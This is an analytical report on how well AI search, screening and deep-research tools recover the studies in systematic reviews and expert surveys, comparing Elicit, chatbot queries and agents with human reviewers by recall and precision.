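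Using titles as queries could overstate or understate how well the tool performs in practice. Cochrane titles are unusually plain, often in the form "exercise for depression", which suits a semantic search. Reviewers in other fields may have questions that no short phrase captures. But a title also leaves out most of the eligibility criteria, such as the comparison treatment or the patients' ages, so a reviewer who typed a fuller question might get better results than the test suggests.

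Counting only studies with a working DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, favours the tool. Older trials, conference abstracts, theses and unpublished reports are less likely to have a DOI and are also harder to find. If 20% of a review's studies had no DOI and the search found half of those, its recall of the whole list would be 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86%. If it found none of them, recall would be 76%. Tang and colleagues do not report what share of studies they excluded for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

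Their abstract also omits the number of results that each search returned, which is essential for interpreting recall. Reaching 95% recall with 20,000 results would leave reviewers far more to screen than reaching it with 200. Elicit's product can gather up to 40,000 papers for one review.

Average recall can be high even when recall is poor for some reviews. Tang and colleagues gave each review equal weight, so a review with 3 studies counted as much as one with 60. If 80% of the reviews had perfect recall and the other 20% had 75%, the mean would be 95%.

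### Screening in the same test

To test abstract screening, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the MEDLINE searches of 108 reviews and had the tool classify the resulting papers. It kept 96.9% of 931 relevant papers and rejected 92.5% of 5,162 irrelevant ones. It therefore missed about 29 relevant papers and wrongly kept about 387 irrelevant ones, for a precision of about 70%.

That precision is much higher than most reviewers would see. Relevant papers made up 15% of the test set, compared with about 3% of the records that a typical health search retrieves. At 3%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 29%. The test set also had only about 48 irrelevant papers per review, whereas a real search can return thousands. The specificity would carry over to a full search only if those 48 were as difficult to reject as the other irrelevant papers.

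At the full-text stage, the tool assessed 377 open-access papers from 74 reviews, with a recall of 99.5% and a specificity of 70.1%. These percentages imply that it missed one of about 213 eligible papers and kept about 49 of the 164 ineligible ones, so a person would still have to check the final list.

Tang and colleagues tested each stage separately, on different sets of reviews. If the three recall figures applied to one review, the combined recall would be 0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995 = 0.916, or about 92 of every 100 studies. That is below the 95% that each stage reaches on its own, but it is good for a process with so little human work and better than many human searches achieve. No human team repeated the tasks, so the test measures how closely the tool reproduces Cochrane's decisions, not whether people given the same material would do better.

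### What the developers claim

Elicit overstates its search result when it advertises that a single semantic search "retrieves 95% of the studies that ended up in the final review", because it doesn't mention that the test was restricted to studies with a DOI. The company acknowledges that semantic search is less transparent and less reproducible than keyword search. Its review product now runs both, and it advises users to start with several keyword searches, then add a semantic search to catch core papers they missed. This is a more modest role than replacing the expert search. Independent tests of Elicit have also found much lower recall than the company reports.

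In August 2026 Elicit also reported a recall of 60.3% in the top 50 results on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions for which experts have listed relevant articles. This differs from the company's other headline figure largely because the two tests count different things. The BioASQ figure counts only relevant articles among the first 50 results, so even a perfect ranking can reach only 62.5% on a question with 80 relevant articles. The Cochrane test involved short lists of included studies, and the developers have not stated a comparable limit on the number of results. The questions also differ, since a Cochrane title describes a topic for which reviewers have selected a few trials by strict criteria, whereas a BioASQ question may have many articles that help to answer it.

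The 60.3% is more relevant to a reader who will look at only one or two pages of results, and the 95% to a review team that will screen everything the search returns.

Nested Knowledge, another company that sells software for the whole review process, mainly claims that automation saves labour. It cites an evaluation of live projects at Certara, a consultancy for drug developers. Grys and colleagues presented the evaluation at ISPOR Europe in 2025. Automation cut the workload in key steps by an average of 85% while "maintaining or surpassing human-level accuracy". Nested Knowledge calls the evaluation independent. Work on live projects is also closer to ordinary use than a test on finished reviews.

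However, neither number establishes how many of the relevant studies the software found. A screener can save 85% of the reading whether its recall is 99% or 60%, and accuracy is a poor measure of completeness. Cochrane's rating of the software doesn't establish this either. In Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Nested Knowledge scores 8 out of 10 for alignment with standards on the responsible use of AI in reviews, and otto-SR and Elicit score 7 each. Cochrane used those scores to help choose tools for a trial in ongoing review updates, and that trial will measure recall directly.

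## The case that AI search tools miss too much to replace expert searching

Many librarians and review methodologists accept that language models can screen but doubt that they can search. Screening can't recover studies that the search missed, and in most of the tests where models scored well, people had already done the searching. *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche* (Klerings, 2025) reviewed the evidence up to August 2025 and found promising results across models for screening and data extraction, but not for searching. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, concludes that models can write search syntax but cannot yet search on their own reliably enough for a systematic review.

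### Language models that write Boolean queries

Besides synonyms for each concept, a Boolean query usually contains subject headings, standard labels that indexers attach to records. These catch articles whose authors chose unusual words. Scells (2023) gives an example of a software-built query that uses both. The question was about testing for galactomannan, a substance released by the mould *Aspergillus*, to detect invasive aspergillosis in people with weak immune systems. The software produced four groups of terms, for galactomannan, "invasive", aspergillosis and "patients", and joined them with AND.

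A record has to match all four groups. To match the fourth, it needs the word "patients" in its title or abstract, or the subject heading of that name. A relevant study whose abstract describes "62 children after bone marrow transplants" could therefore be missed. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, the first three groups match 95 of them, and 20 of those 95 don't match the fourth. Adding the fourth group then cuts recall from 95% to 75%, and the only benefit is having fewer laboratory and animal studies to screen.

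Joining synonyms with AND does more damage. If a model treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as two concepts, the query finds only records that use both terms. Models also invent subject headings, a complaint that appears in UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching*, a librarian's annotated reading list. An invented heading does little harm alongside good synonyms, but if a group contains only invented headings, the whole query can return nothing.

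*Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2023), an early test, found that ChatGPT's queries traded recall for high precision. The researchers considered this acceptable for rapid reviews, where teams accept some loss of completeness to save time. According to Klerings, two other teams later tried to reproduce an influential 2023 study, almost certainly this one, and got worse results. The original researchers replied that their method included removing faulty queries by hand and refining the first attempt automatically. Someone who runs ChatGPT's first query unchanged is therefore using a weaker method than the one they evaluated.

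Klerings also cites a benchmark for queries written by people, which have a median recall of 88% (range 65% to 100%) and a precision of about 2%. General-purpose models given only a prompt averaged between 4% and 31.6% recall in one group of studies and between 15% and 43.6% in a newer group. The same prompt often gave very different results in the same model.

Two pilot studies reached recall of 96.8% and 91.8% by training models further on thousands of examples, but precision fell to 0.03% and 0.15%. At 0.03%, a search returns more than 3,000 records for every relevant one, compared with about 50 for a typical human query. A language model could screen those records cheaply, but even at 94% specificity it would leave people about 200 irrelevant records to read for each relevant study.

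### What a mean of 0.87 hides

Models write much better queries when they work through the question in steps. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 81 published reviews with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The first prompt extracts the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). The second turns these into a few main concepts. The third lists synonyms, spelling variants, abbreviations and members of each concept, such as "Lebanon" for "Arab countries". The last prompt groups overlapping concepts with OR and joins the groups with AND.

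The researchers first skipped the opening step and used PICO elements supplied with the dataset, which gave a mean recall of 0.62. Mean recall rose to 0.87 when they had the model write a structured objective from each review's title and abstract and extract the PICO elements from that. Plain GPT-4o had a mean recall of 0.10 in their comparison.

A mean of 0.87 is about level with the human median of 88%, and it is the best evidence against the librarians' view of model-written queries. But the individual results were much more extreme than the mean suggests:

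| | Supplied PICO elements | Full chain of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Queries that found every included article | 35 | 62 |
| Queries that found some | 28 | 16 |
| Queries that found none | 18 | 3 |

Judging by the means, the queries in the "some" row found only a little over half of their articles in both versions. With the full chain, a team had roughly a three in four chance of finding every study. Otherwise it typically missed about half, and in 3 cases out of 81 it missed them all. A human searcher who consistently found 87% would be easier to plan around, because citation chasing can often recover the last few studies but has nothing to start from when a search finds none.

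Nasser and colleagues also report means that exclude queries scoring below 0.2, to match how the developers of a competing method reported theirs. This raises the means from 0.62 to 0.80 and from 0.87 to 0.90. Judging by the arithmetic, the excluded queries were probably the 18 and the 3 that found nothing, which are the failures a review team most needs to know about.

The test was also easier than a new review would be. The dataset identifies included studies by their PubMed numbers, so studies outside PubMed did not count as misses. The researchers excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, which probably removed many broad topics. They also did not measure precision. The objectives came from the abstracts of finished reviews, written by people who had already read the studies and knew the field's vocabulary.

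A new review would have a protocol, which may be a better starting point than an abstract. The researchers examined five queries with recall below 0.5. Three had failed because the title and abstract did not convey the review's full scope, and all three found every article when the researchers used the objective from the protocol instead. In the fourth case, an article used "workers" where the query called for "adults". The fifth query was based on a paper that was not a systematic review and should not have been in the dataset. Three repaired queries are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that some of the failures came from poor instructions to the model.

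Models might also check queries people have written. In one experiment that Klerings describes, researchers planted typing and logic errors in six search strategies. Models caught 75% to 93% of the errors, compared with 93% for human reviewers. The models were much worse at fixing the errors. Each model produced six corrected strategies, but only two of ChatGPT's would run, one of Claude's and none of Gemini's.

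### Chatbots that return a list of papers

Researchers can also skip the query and ask a chatbot for the relevant papers. Clark's team at Bond University in Australia found that generative AI missed 68% to 96% of studies, with a median of 91%. In the two of their three studies that reported reading load, people would have had to read 9 to 1,287 records from AI searches to find each relevant one, compared with 9 to 35 from human searches. In the one study that measured time, the AI was faster, taking 5 to 57 minutes compared with 644 for people.

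Clark and colleagues rated most of the 19 studies in their synthesis, including those on other tasks, as having a high or unclear risk of bias. Some of those biases would have favoured the AI, because researchers often knew the correct answers beforehand or adjusted their prompts to improve the results. Unfair testing is therefore unlikely to explain such low recall. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem, because three studies published by January 2025 cannot support a general claim about tools in use at the end of 2026.

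In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2026) show how quickly such results can change. They asked chatbots to find the 18 studies in their own review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer, using a simple prompt like one a novice might write. In February 2025, ChatGPT with o3-mini-high found 8 of the studies and invented 10 papers. Gemini 2.0 Flash found none and invented 30.

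Two months later, ChatGPT with o4-mini-high found 9 and invented none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now using its Deep Research feature, found 13, a recall of 72%, and listed nothing irrelevant. Grok 3 found 8, Mistral's Le Chat found 3, and DeepSeek R1 found 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no access to PubMed and declined the task in both rounds.

Even Gemini missed 5 of the 18 studies, and with a sample this small, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 90%. Its score may also be too high, because the team had already published its review and any chatbot with web access could have taken studies from that article during the search task. In a later task, Grok found the article online and presented its table as an answer.

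### Elicit against four reviews

AI search assistants should do better than general chatbots because they search a database of real papers. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit's paid systematic review product on four recent reviews. Golder had worked on two of them, for which an experienced information specialist had done the searches, and the other two were Cochrane reviews. In February and March 2025, the researchers entered each review's question, and Elicit returned the 500 papers it ranked most relevant. They adjusted its screening criteria to match the review's, and Elicit then screened the papers automatically.

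When Elicit kept a paper that the original review did not contain, the researchers asked the review's authors whether it qualified, and eleven such papers did. The relevant papers in the table are these eleven and the 195 articles in the original reviews. The table lists the papers Elicit retrieved separately from those it kept after screening.

| Review | Relevant articles | Elicit retrieved | Elicit kept | Elicit's recall | Original review's recall |
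|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 27 | 16 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 24 | 13 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 35.6% | 91.1% |
| All four | 206 | 115 | 81 | 39% | 95% |

Elicit's recall averaged 39.5% across the four reviews, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. The original reviews' true recall is at most 94.5%, because the count leaves out any study that both Elicit and the reviewers missed. But such studies would lower Elicit's recall too, so no plausible number of them would close a gap this wide.

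Elicit missed more relevant articles in retrieval than in screening. It never retrieved 91, and it wrongly rejected 34 that it had retrieved. Even with perfect screening, its recall would have been only 56%. Most of the articles it failed to retrieve were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches, so gaps in the database explain only a small part of the retrieval failures.

Elicit's 500-paper limit must have hurt its results on some topics, but the limit alone doesn't explain what it missed. Reviewers of the physical activity programmes had screened 4,868 records, almost ten times as many as Elicit could return. On vaping, the human searches produced only 381 records, which included 56 of the relevant articles, while Elicit's 500 included 27.

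Lau and Golder report much higher precision for Elicit, averaging 41.8% compared with 7.55% for the original searches. This comparison is unfair to the human searchers because it uses Elicit's list after screening and theirs before screening. If Elicit returned the full 500 papers each time, its average precision before screening was 5.75%. That is higher than the precision of the human searches on the two reviews with thousands of records and lower on the two with a few hundred.

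Elicit's screening was also erratic. It kept nine physical activity papers from before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. It rejected one eligible breast reconstruction study because it scored 4.8, but kept others with the same score. It treated two copies of one article as different papers, then accepted one and rejected the other.

The best argument for using Elicit alongside an expert search is the eleven extra articles it found, at least one for every review. Neither MEDLINE nor Embase indexed the four extra fertility trials. The extra physical activity paper was in PsycINFO, a psychology database that the reviewers had searched, and it matched the rest of their query. They missed it because they had used AND to add a filter for economic studies, so expert queries can fail in the same way as a model's.

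Lau and Golder therefore recommend Elicit for preliminary searches, for finding relevant papers to test a query against, and for a supplementary search at the end. They reject it as the main search both because of its recall and because users cannot see or repeat its query. The EPPI Centre, a British group that develops review methods, also suggests using such assistants for exploratory searches and for assembling test sets.

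### Other tests of search assistants

An earlier test of Elicit gave a similar result. *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review* (Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) on technology that helps older people live at home. That umbrella review, *Is research on 'smart living environments' based on unobtrusive technologies* (Tannou, Lihoreau and colleagues, 2023), included 17 reviews. Lau and Golder report that the Elicit search, run in April 2023, found 3 of the 17, a recall of 17.6%, and 3 eligible reviews that the human search had missed.

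Lau and Golder recalculated their own results in the same way, leaving out the new finds, and got 25.0%, 24.0%, 66.7% and 29.3%. They suggest these higher figures may reflect improvements to Elicit over the following two years. But finding 3 of 17 is compatible with a true recall of about 4% to 43%, a range that includes three of the four newer figures. The topics also differed, so the comparison cannot establish whether Elicit had improved.

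The four studies of Elicit and Consensus that Klerings reviewed found average recall between 19.6% and 43.5%. In one of them, repeating the same prompt in Elicit gave different results. Canada's Drug Agency, which commissions evidence reviews for health policy, tried Microsoft Copilot and two other tools on seven completed projects. UBC Wiki summarises the agency's results as inconsistent and variable from task to task.

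AI search results were still unstable in 2026. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared the results of four widely available tools, over 16 runs, with a librarian's list of 37 studies. Plain-language prompts often returned fewer papers than requested, the citations had recurring faults, and the results overlapped little with the librarian's list. When the tools instead wrote Boolean queries for the Scopus database, more runs finished and more records were traceable, but repeated runs still produced different sets of papers.

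The overlap was low partly because Kudelka's audit collected at most 20 records per run, so even a perfect run could have found only 54% of the 37 studies. This limit is realistic for students, the audit's main concern, because few of them read past the first page or two. However, the audit does not measure what a review team could find by exporting all the results. The instability matters to both groups, since a team that cannot reproduce its search has no fixed result to report or check.

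Undermind, which runs a series of semantic searches, using the results of each to plan the next, could perform differently. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Nekolaichuk (2026) set out to measure its recall and precision against 50 systematic reviews from exercise science journals, running each question twice to check whether the results repeat. That would be a much larger independent test than any of Elicit. The abstract for the June 2026 conference talk described the analysis as still under way and gave no results.

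### Newer products and repeat tests

Developers can fairly object that many of these tests measured products that have since changed. When Kung reviewed Elicit in April 2023 (*Elicit*, 2023), it was a free research assistant that tried to identify the top papers in a field, not all of them. Even in March 2025, Elicit expected users of its systematic review product to start with papers they had found elsewhere and then add its own search.

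In October 2025, Elicit introduced keyword searches of its own database, PubMed and the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov, which it describes as fully reproducible. Its newer limit is 40,000 papers, up from 500 in Lau and Golder's test. These changes meet two of the librarians' objections. The keyword searches also make it harder to credit the software with the result, because an expert can now write the query.

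Researchers have re-tested some of the low scores more thoroughly than others. They have tested queries from a single prompt the most, and these did poorly in repeated studies up to 2025. The chained prompts then raised recall sharply without a newer model, so some of the earlier failure came from how people used the models. Sollini and colleagues repeated their chatbot test only once, after two months, on a single topic.

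The main newer evidence on Elicit is the 95% mean recall that Tang and colleagues reported. Elicit staff co-wrote that study, so it is not an independent re-test. It also did not repeat Lau and Golder's earlier test, although its sample may include the two Cochrane reviews they used. In the earlier test, before any screening, Elicit had retrieved 77% of the relevant articles on fertility treatment and 53% of those on breast reconstruction. A better search engine could account for much of the difference, but so could longer lists of results or the exclusion of studies without a DOI. Outsiders cannot separate these explanations without results for individual reviews.

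## How much of the expert literature deep-research agents find

A deep-research agent reads some of its search results and then searches again, so in principle it can recover from a poor first query. OpenAI introduced its version in February 2025, and Google, Anthropic and others offer similar products. In tests against literature surveys written by experts, the best agents have listed only about a quarter of the papers the experts used. Some of these tests exaggerate the shortfall because agents write short reports.

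### How an agent searches

*Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) outlines the basic loop of planning, searching, analysing and writing. Suppose a user asks for a report on exercise as a treatment for depression. The model splits the question into parts, such as trials in adults, trials in teenagers and comparisons with drugs. It writes a few queries for each part, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results. The model opens some of them, takes notes and uses these to write more queries, perhaps one about yoga if a trial report mentions it. The agent stops searching when the model rates its notes as sufficient or it reaches a limit on time or searches, and then writes the report.

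Some products divide the work among agents. In Anthropic's version, a lead agent plans the research and several subagents explore different parts of the topic at the same time (Romanov and Niederer, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, 2025).

An agent can miss relevant papers at each step. If no query matches a paper, the search engine never returns it. If the paper ranks fortieth and the model opens only the first ten results, it never reads the paper. The model can also read a paper and leave it out of the report, perhaps because another source supports the same point. In the open-source agent that Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues published with *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a language model discards results it rates irrelevant and ranks the rest. The agent then writes the report from only the top-ranked results.

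An agent's recall depends on the stage at which it is measured. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, the searches return 60 of them, the model opens 40, and the report cites 25. Recall is then 60% for papers retrieved, 40% for papers opened, and 25% for papers cited. A longer report could include some of the 35 papers that the agent retrieved but didn't cite, but only better searching could find the 40 that the searches missed. Most tests score the final output, so they can't distinguish papers the agent never retrieved from papers it retrieved and left out.

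### Seventy-two surveys as the reference standard

The most detailed test uses surveys, which are review articles that map a field of research. Survey writers choose which papers to cite, whereas a systematic review includes every study that meets fixed criteria. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 200 surveys of research on large language models and kept the 72 that had a clear scope, many citations and a diagram sorting the field into branches. Other papers had cited these 72 surveys an average of 354.5 times each. Annotators with doctorates copied the diagrams and matched the papers each survey cited to the branches, producing a reference standard of 3,815 papers, or about 53 per survey.

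In November and December 2025, the researchers gave each survey's title to seven agents through their ordinary product interfaces. They told each agent that the user was preparing a survey on the topic, and asked it to collect relevant papers and arrange their titles in a tree of subtopics. They didn't specify how many papers to list.

OpenAI's Deep Research, which ran on the o3 model, had the highest recall, 20.92%, and a precision of 29.29%. It listed about 35 papers per survey, and about 11 of them were among the experts' 53. Gemini had a recall of 15.23% and Grok 12.82%. Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao had recalls between 3.15% and 6.61%.

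The headline recall for o3 is slightly higher than its average over three runs, which was 17.76% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The ranking of the other agents is less reliable, because some received different instructions. The prompt for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao allowed only papers available on arXiv, an online archive of preprints, so these agents could not list expert-cited papers that were not there. Because of a template error, Gemini's prompt gave "LLM alignment" as the topic of every survey.

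An agent that found the original survey online could have copied its references. Agents listed the survey itself in 119 of 504 runs, but 77 of those were by Qwen, whose recall was only 4.35%. Copying therefore seems to have done little to raise the scores.

Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents on the same surveys:

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
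| o3, original test | 35.4 | 20.92% | 29.29% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.2 | 20.89% | 18.71% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.4 | 23.75% | 13.73% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 25.14% | 8.00% |

The newer agents gained recall mainly by listing more papers. GPT-5.6-sol listed 59 more papers per survey than o3 but found only one or two more of the experts' papers. Qwen3.8-Max listed about 136 more than o3 and found about two more of the experts' papers.

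The re-test was probably harder than the original, so it may understate the progress. The researchers replaced the survey's title with a neutral description, told the agents not to copy existing surveys, and counted failed runs as zero. They also used the models through APIs with web search instead of using the finished products. Still, a recall of 25% is far below what a reviewer would accept from a main search.

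WisPaper, a specialised search tool, did about as well, with a recall of 22.26%. To test it, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WISPAPER*, turned each survey title into a request to "find papers on" the topic. Their system wrote several queries and a checklist of criteria, checked each candidate paper against the list, and kept those that matched fully or partly.

The researchers present this as an improvement on o3, but WisPaper found only about 51 more of the 3,815 papers, a difference smaller than the variation between o3's own runs. They do not report precision or the number of papers listed, so WisPaper's small lead may come from a longer list. Several of the researchers also worked on TaxoBench, so the result is not independent.

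### Short reports and long bibliographies

Defenders of these agents can object that nobody designed a report with 40 sources to reproduce a survey's bibliography. The arithmetic supports them, because list length limits recall:

Recall = precision × (papers listed / papers in the reference standard)

If a survey cites 153 papers, a report that cites 40 papers can have a recall of at most 26%.

This limit explains much of the very low recall in another test. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 100 prompts based on published surveys that cited an average of 153 papers. Each prompt described the survey's topic, in anything from one sentence to a detailed request, and included an instruction to use only papers published before a certain date. Some models ignored the date and retrieved the original survey, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it.

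In July 2025, OpenAI's agent had a recall of 3.3% and Gemini's had 3.6%. OpenAI's reports contained about 10 references each, so recall would have been only about 6% even if every reference had matched the survey. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary measure. Precision is more informative for such short lists. Of OpenAI's references, 38.5% matched the survey, compared with 14.5% of Gemini's. Gemini gave more than three times as many references as OpenAI, but its recall was only 0.3 percentage points higher.

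The objection explains much less of the result on TaxoBench. o3 listed 35 papers and the average reference list contained 53, so it could have reached a recall of about 67%. The newer agents listed more papers than the average reference list contained, so length was no longer the main limit, but they still missed at least three-quarters of the experts' papers. The prompt also asked for papers for a survey, not a short answer.

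A paper that the experts left out may still be relevant. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate the relevance of the sources that agents and human authors cited. The sources cited by OpenAI's agent scored 0.629 out of 1, slightly above the 0.585 for those cited by human authors. Some of the mismatch with expert lists is therefore probably due to agents choosing different relevant papers. That makes low precision less of a concern, but the reports still omit particular papers that a reader may need.

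Their benchmark is also a fairer test of short reports. It uses the related-work sections of 63 recent computer science papers. These sections describe earlier research on the same problem and cite an average of 23 sources. An agent received a paper's abstract and had to write the section using only sources from arXiv. The researchers counted only the "important" references, those that the paper's authors could not have dropped or replaced with another source. OpenAI's agent found 18.7% of them, the highest share of any system in the main test.

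A language model decided which references were important, and it agreed with human annotators on 65.9% of them, when chance would give about 50%. The 18.7% is therefore only a rough estimate of the share of indispensable papers the agent found. But a long bibliography can't explain the low score, because the human sections are short.

When Patel and colleagues switched their own agent from arXiv's search to Tavily, a commercial service, and kept the same language models, its coverage of important references fell from 15.2% to 7.0%. When they gave the agent the important references directly, the share of the human-written section's key facts that appeared in its report rose from 31% to 53%. Poor searching therefore explained part of the missing content, but the agent still left out nearly half of the key facts when it had the sources.

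In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for a well-designed search. Their Asta Paper Finder, a specialised agent, scored 39.7 on 267 computer science requests, while a general-purpose agent scored 26.4 with GPT-5 and 19.3 with o3. Paper Finder ran on older, cheaper models, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, and cost about 6 cents per request, against 43 cents for the general agent with GPT-5. These scores are not comparable with the recall figures from TaxoBench, but they suggest that a better search procedure can matter more than a newer model. The researchers consider the task far from solved.

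Agents are better suited to narrow questions than to whole fields. In a small test by Sollini and colleagues, Gemini's Deep Research feature found 13 of 18 studies. An ordinary report can easily include 18 studies, so the test is fair to a tool that writes short answers.

Evaluators can also fairly judge a short report by the share of its sources that experts would have chosen, or by whether it contains the few papers that any expert would cite. If the user wants a single fact, the best test is whether the answer is correct, which is how *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) scores such tasks. A full bibliography is a fair standard when the user has asked for all the relevant papers. It is also the right standard when someone treats a report as evidence that no other research exists, even if the developers intended only a summary.

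### Scores for comprehensiveness without a list

Many benchmarks rate how comprehensive a report is without checking which papers it cites. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 expert-written research tasks in 22 fields. A language model judges each report by criteria adapted to the task, and rates its comprehensiveness by how broadly and deeply it covers the topic. The benchmark also measures how many citations support the claims attached to them. A report could score well on both measures and still omit most of the important papers, because the judge has no list of papers the report should cite.

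In *Lacuna*, Weiss, Li and colleagues (2026) scored four agents both ways on the same 25 ReportBench survey tasks. One was their own agent, which searches a large map of machine-learning papers.

| Agent | Judged comprehensiveness, out of 10 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna Deep Research | 8.01 | 2.8% | 33.9% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 7.48 | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-Researcher | 5.31 | 2.2% | 29.0% |
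| STORM | 3.45 | 0.8% | 25.0% |

LangChain's agent had the second-highest rating for comprehensiveness and the lowest recall. Its 25 reports contained 13 matches with the experts' references, compared with 72 for GPT-Researcher, which the judge rated much lower. All four agents had low recall partly because they cited about 6 to 16 papers per report, while the surveys cited about 140. But LangChain's precision was also by far the lowest, which short reports can't explain. Four agents are too few to show how often comprehensiveness ratings and recall differ like this, but the test shows that an agent can be rated highly for comprehensiveness while citing almost none of the experts' sources.

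A checklist of topics makes the judge's task more concrete. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built checklists from Wikipedia for 144 research questions, with an average of about 306 items each. They scored 16 agents on overall coverage, which combines breadth across research directions with depth within them, and the best agent reached 57.04%. This result, from October 2026, is more recent than most of the recall figures, but it measures coverage of topics rather than recall of studies. An agent can cover many topics by reading one good review article without finding the studies behind it.

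### Nine runs of one question

Running the same request several times can expose gaps without an expert list. Romanov and Niederer gave the deep-research products of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompt three times each. They asked for "a number of research articles" on decomposition, a technique for splitting a complex problem into simpler ones for a language model, and said they were especially interested in scientific uses.

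The nine reports cited 157 different papers, and only 3 appeared in every report. Of the 157 papers, 136 (86.6%) appeared in the reports of only one of the three products: 61 in Claude's, 53 in Gemini's and 22 in ChatGPT's.

Repeated runs of the same product also differed. The researchers divided the number of papers that two reports shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. This overlap averaged 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. If two reports cite the same number of papers, a 31% overlap means that about 47% of the papers in each also appear in the other. The equivalent figures are about 37% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. The researchers' conclusion that roughly 70% of the references changed between ChatGPT's runs therefore overstates the difference.

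No report contained more than 44 references, so none could have included more than 28% of the 157 papers. If all 157 were relevant, 28% would be an upper limit on any single report's recall, and any relevant papers that all nine runs missed would lower that limit. But nobody checked every paper against fixed criteria, and the prompt did not ask for all the relevant papers. Two runs could therefore have found the same literature and cited different examples from it. The overlap figures can't distinguish this from searches that missed papers.

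A reader can infer little from a paper's absence from one report. Running the request again finds more papers. Three ChatGPT runs produced 40 different papers, compared with about 20 from one run, and three Claude runs produced 81, compared with about 38. Romanov and Niederer therefore suggest combining several runs and treating the papers that recur most often as a high-confidence set. That set would be a poor substitute for a full search. A paper can recur because it is famous or easy to find, and runs that share a search engine can all miss the same obscure study.

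## The case that human reviews are an incomplete standard

Almost every recall figure so far treats a list compiled by human reviewers as complete. The reviewers have 100% recall on their own list by definition, so a tool can at best equal them. If the tool finds an eligible study that they overlooked, the study counts as a false positive and lowers the tool's precision. Some researchers therefore argue that part of the apparent gap between tools and people comes from errors in the lists.

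### What human screeners miss

The earlier figures of 87% recall for one reviewer and 97% for two come from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*. The 280 volunteers, from 60 countries, each screened 100 abstracts on either a drug treatment or a public health topic. If two readers' errors were independent and a pair kept any record that either reader kept, pairs would have missed about 1.8% of the relevant studies. They missed 2.5%, so people share some of their errors, as models do. Adding a second reader also left more irrelevant records to check, as specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%.

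Professional reviewers may do better than these volunteers, who had completed only a training exercise. The trial also scored the volunteers against two published reviews, so its measure of human error depended on which studies other people had selected.

Less experienced reviewers seem to miss more studies when they screen alone. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) collected 23 tests in which one person screened alone, and the median share of missed studies was 5%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience, one of whom missed 58% in one test. Across 24 reviews at a Canadian children's hospital, letting a single reviewer exclude records lost an average of 8.6% of the eligible ones (*Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*). In a 2026 review, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*,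 a volunteer crowd kept 109 of 123 eligible studies, a recall of 89%. The volunteers had practised on only five records, and the criteria were unusually complex.

A second reader usually catches most of the eligible reports that a single reader misses. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), single reviewers missed an average of 8% of eligible reports, while pairs missed between 0% and 1%. But pairs can do much worse when abstracts are uninformative. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, describe an orthopaedic review in which paired screeners wrongly rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications. The team later found all 11 in the reference lists of included studies.

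Some records are also hard to classify, and a tool may be marked wrong on decisions that people dispute. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, human reviewers disagreed about 22 of 160 abstracts, and another researcher settled each case. The tool's decision differed from the final human decision on 6 of those 22 abstracts (27%) and on 23 of the other 138 (17%). Disputed abstracts added to the tool's error count, but most of its errors were on abstracts that the reviewers had agreed about.

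In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined 108 disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews and attributed only five to human error. In one of the five, two people had overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models had kept it. The researchers attributed the other disagreements to the models' mistakes, vague abstracts, unclear terms or the way they had combined the criteria. These results suggest that human error explains only a small share of screening disagreements, although the researchers were partly judging their own decisions and may have undercounted their errors.

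### What human searches miss

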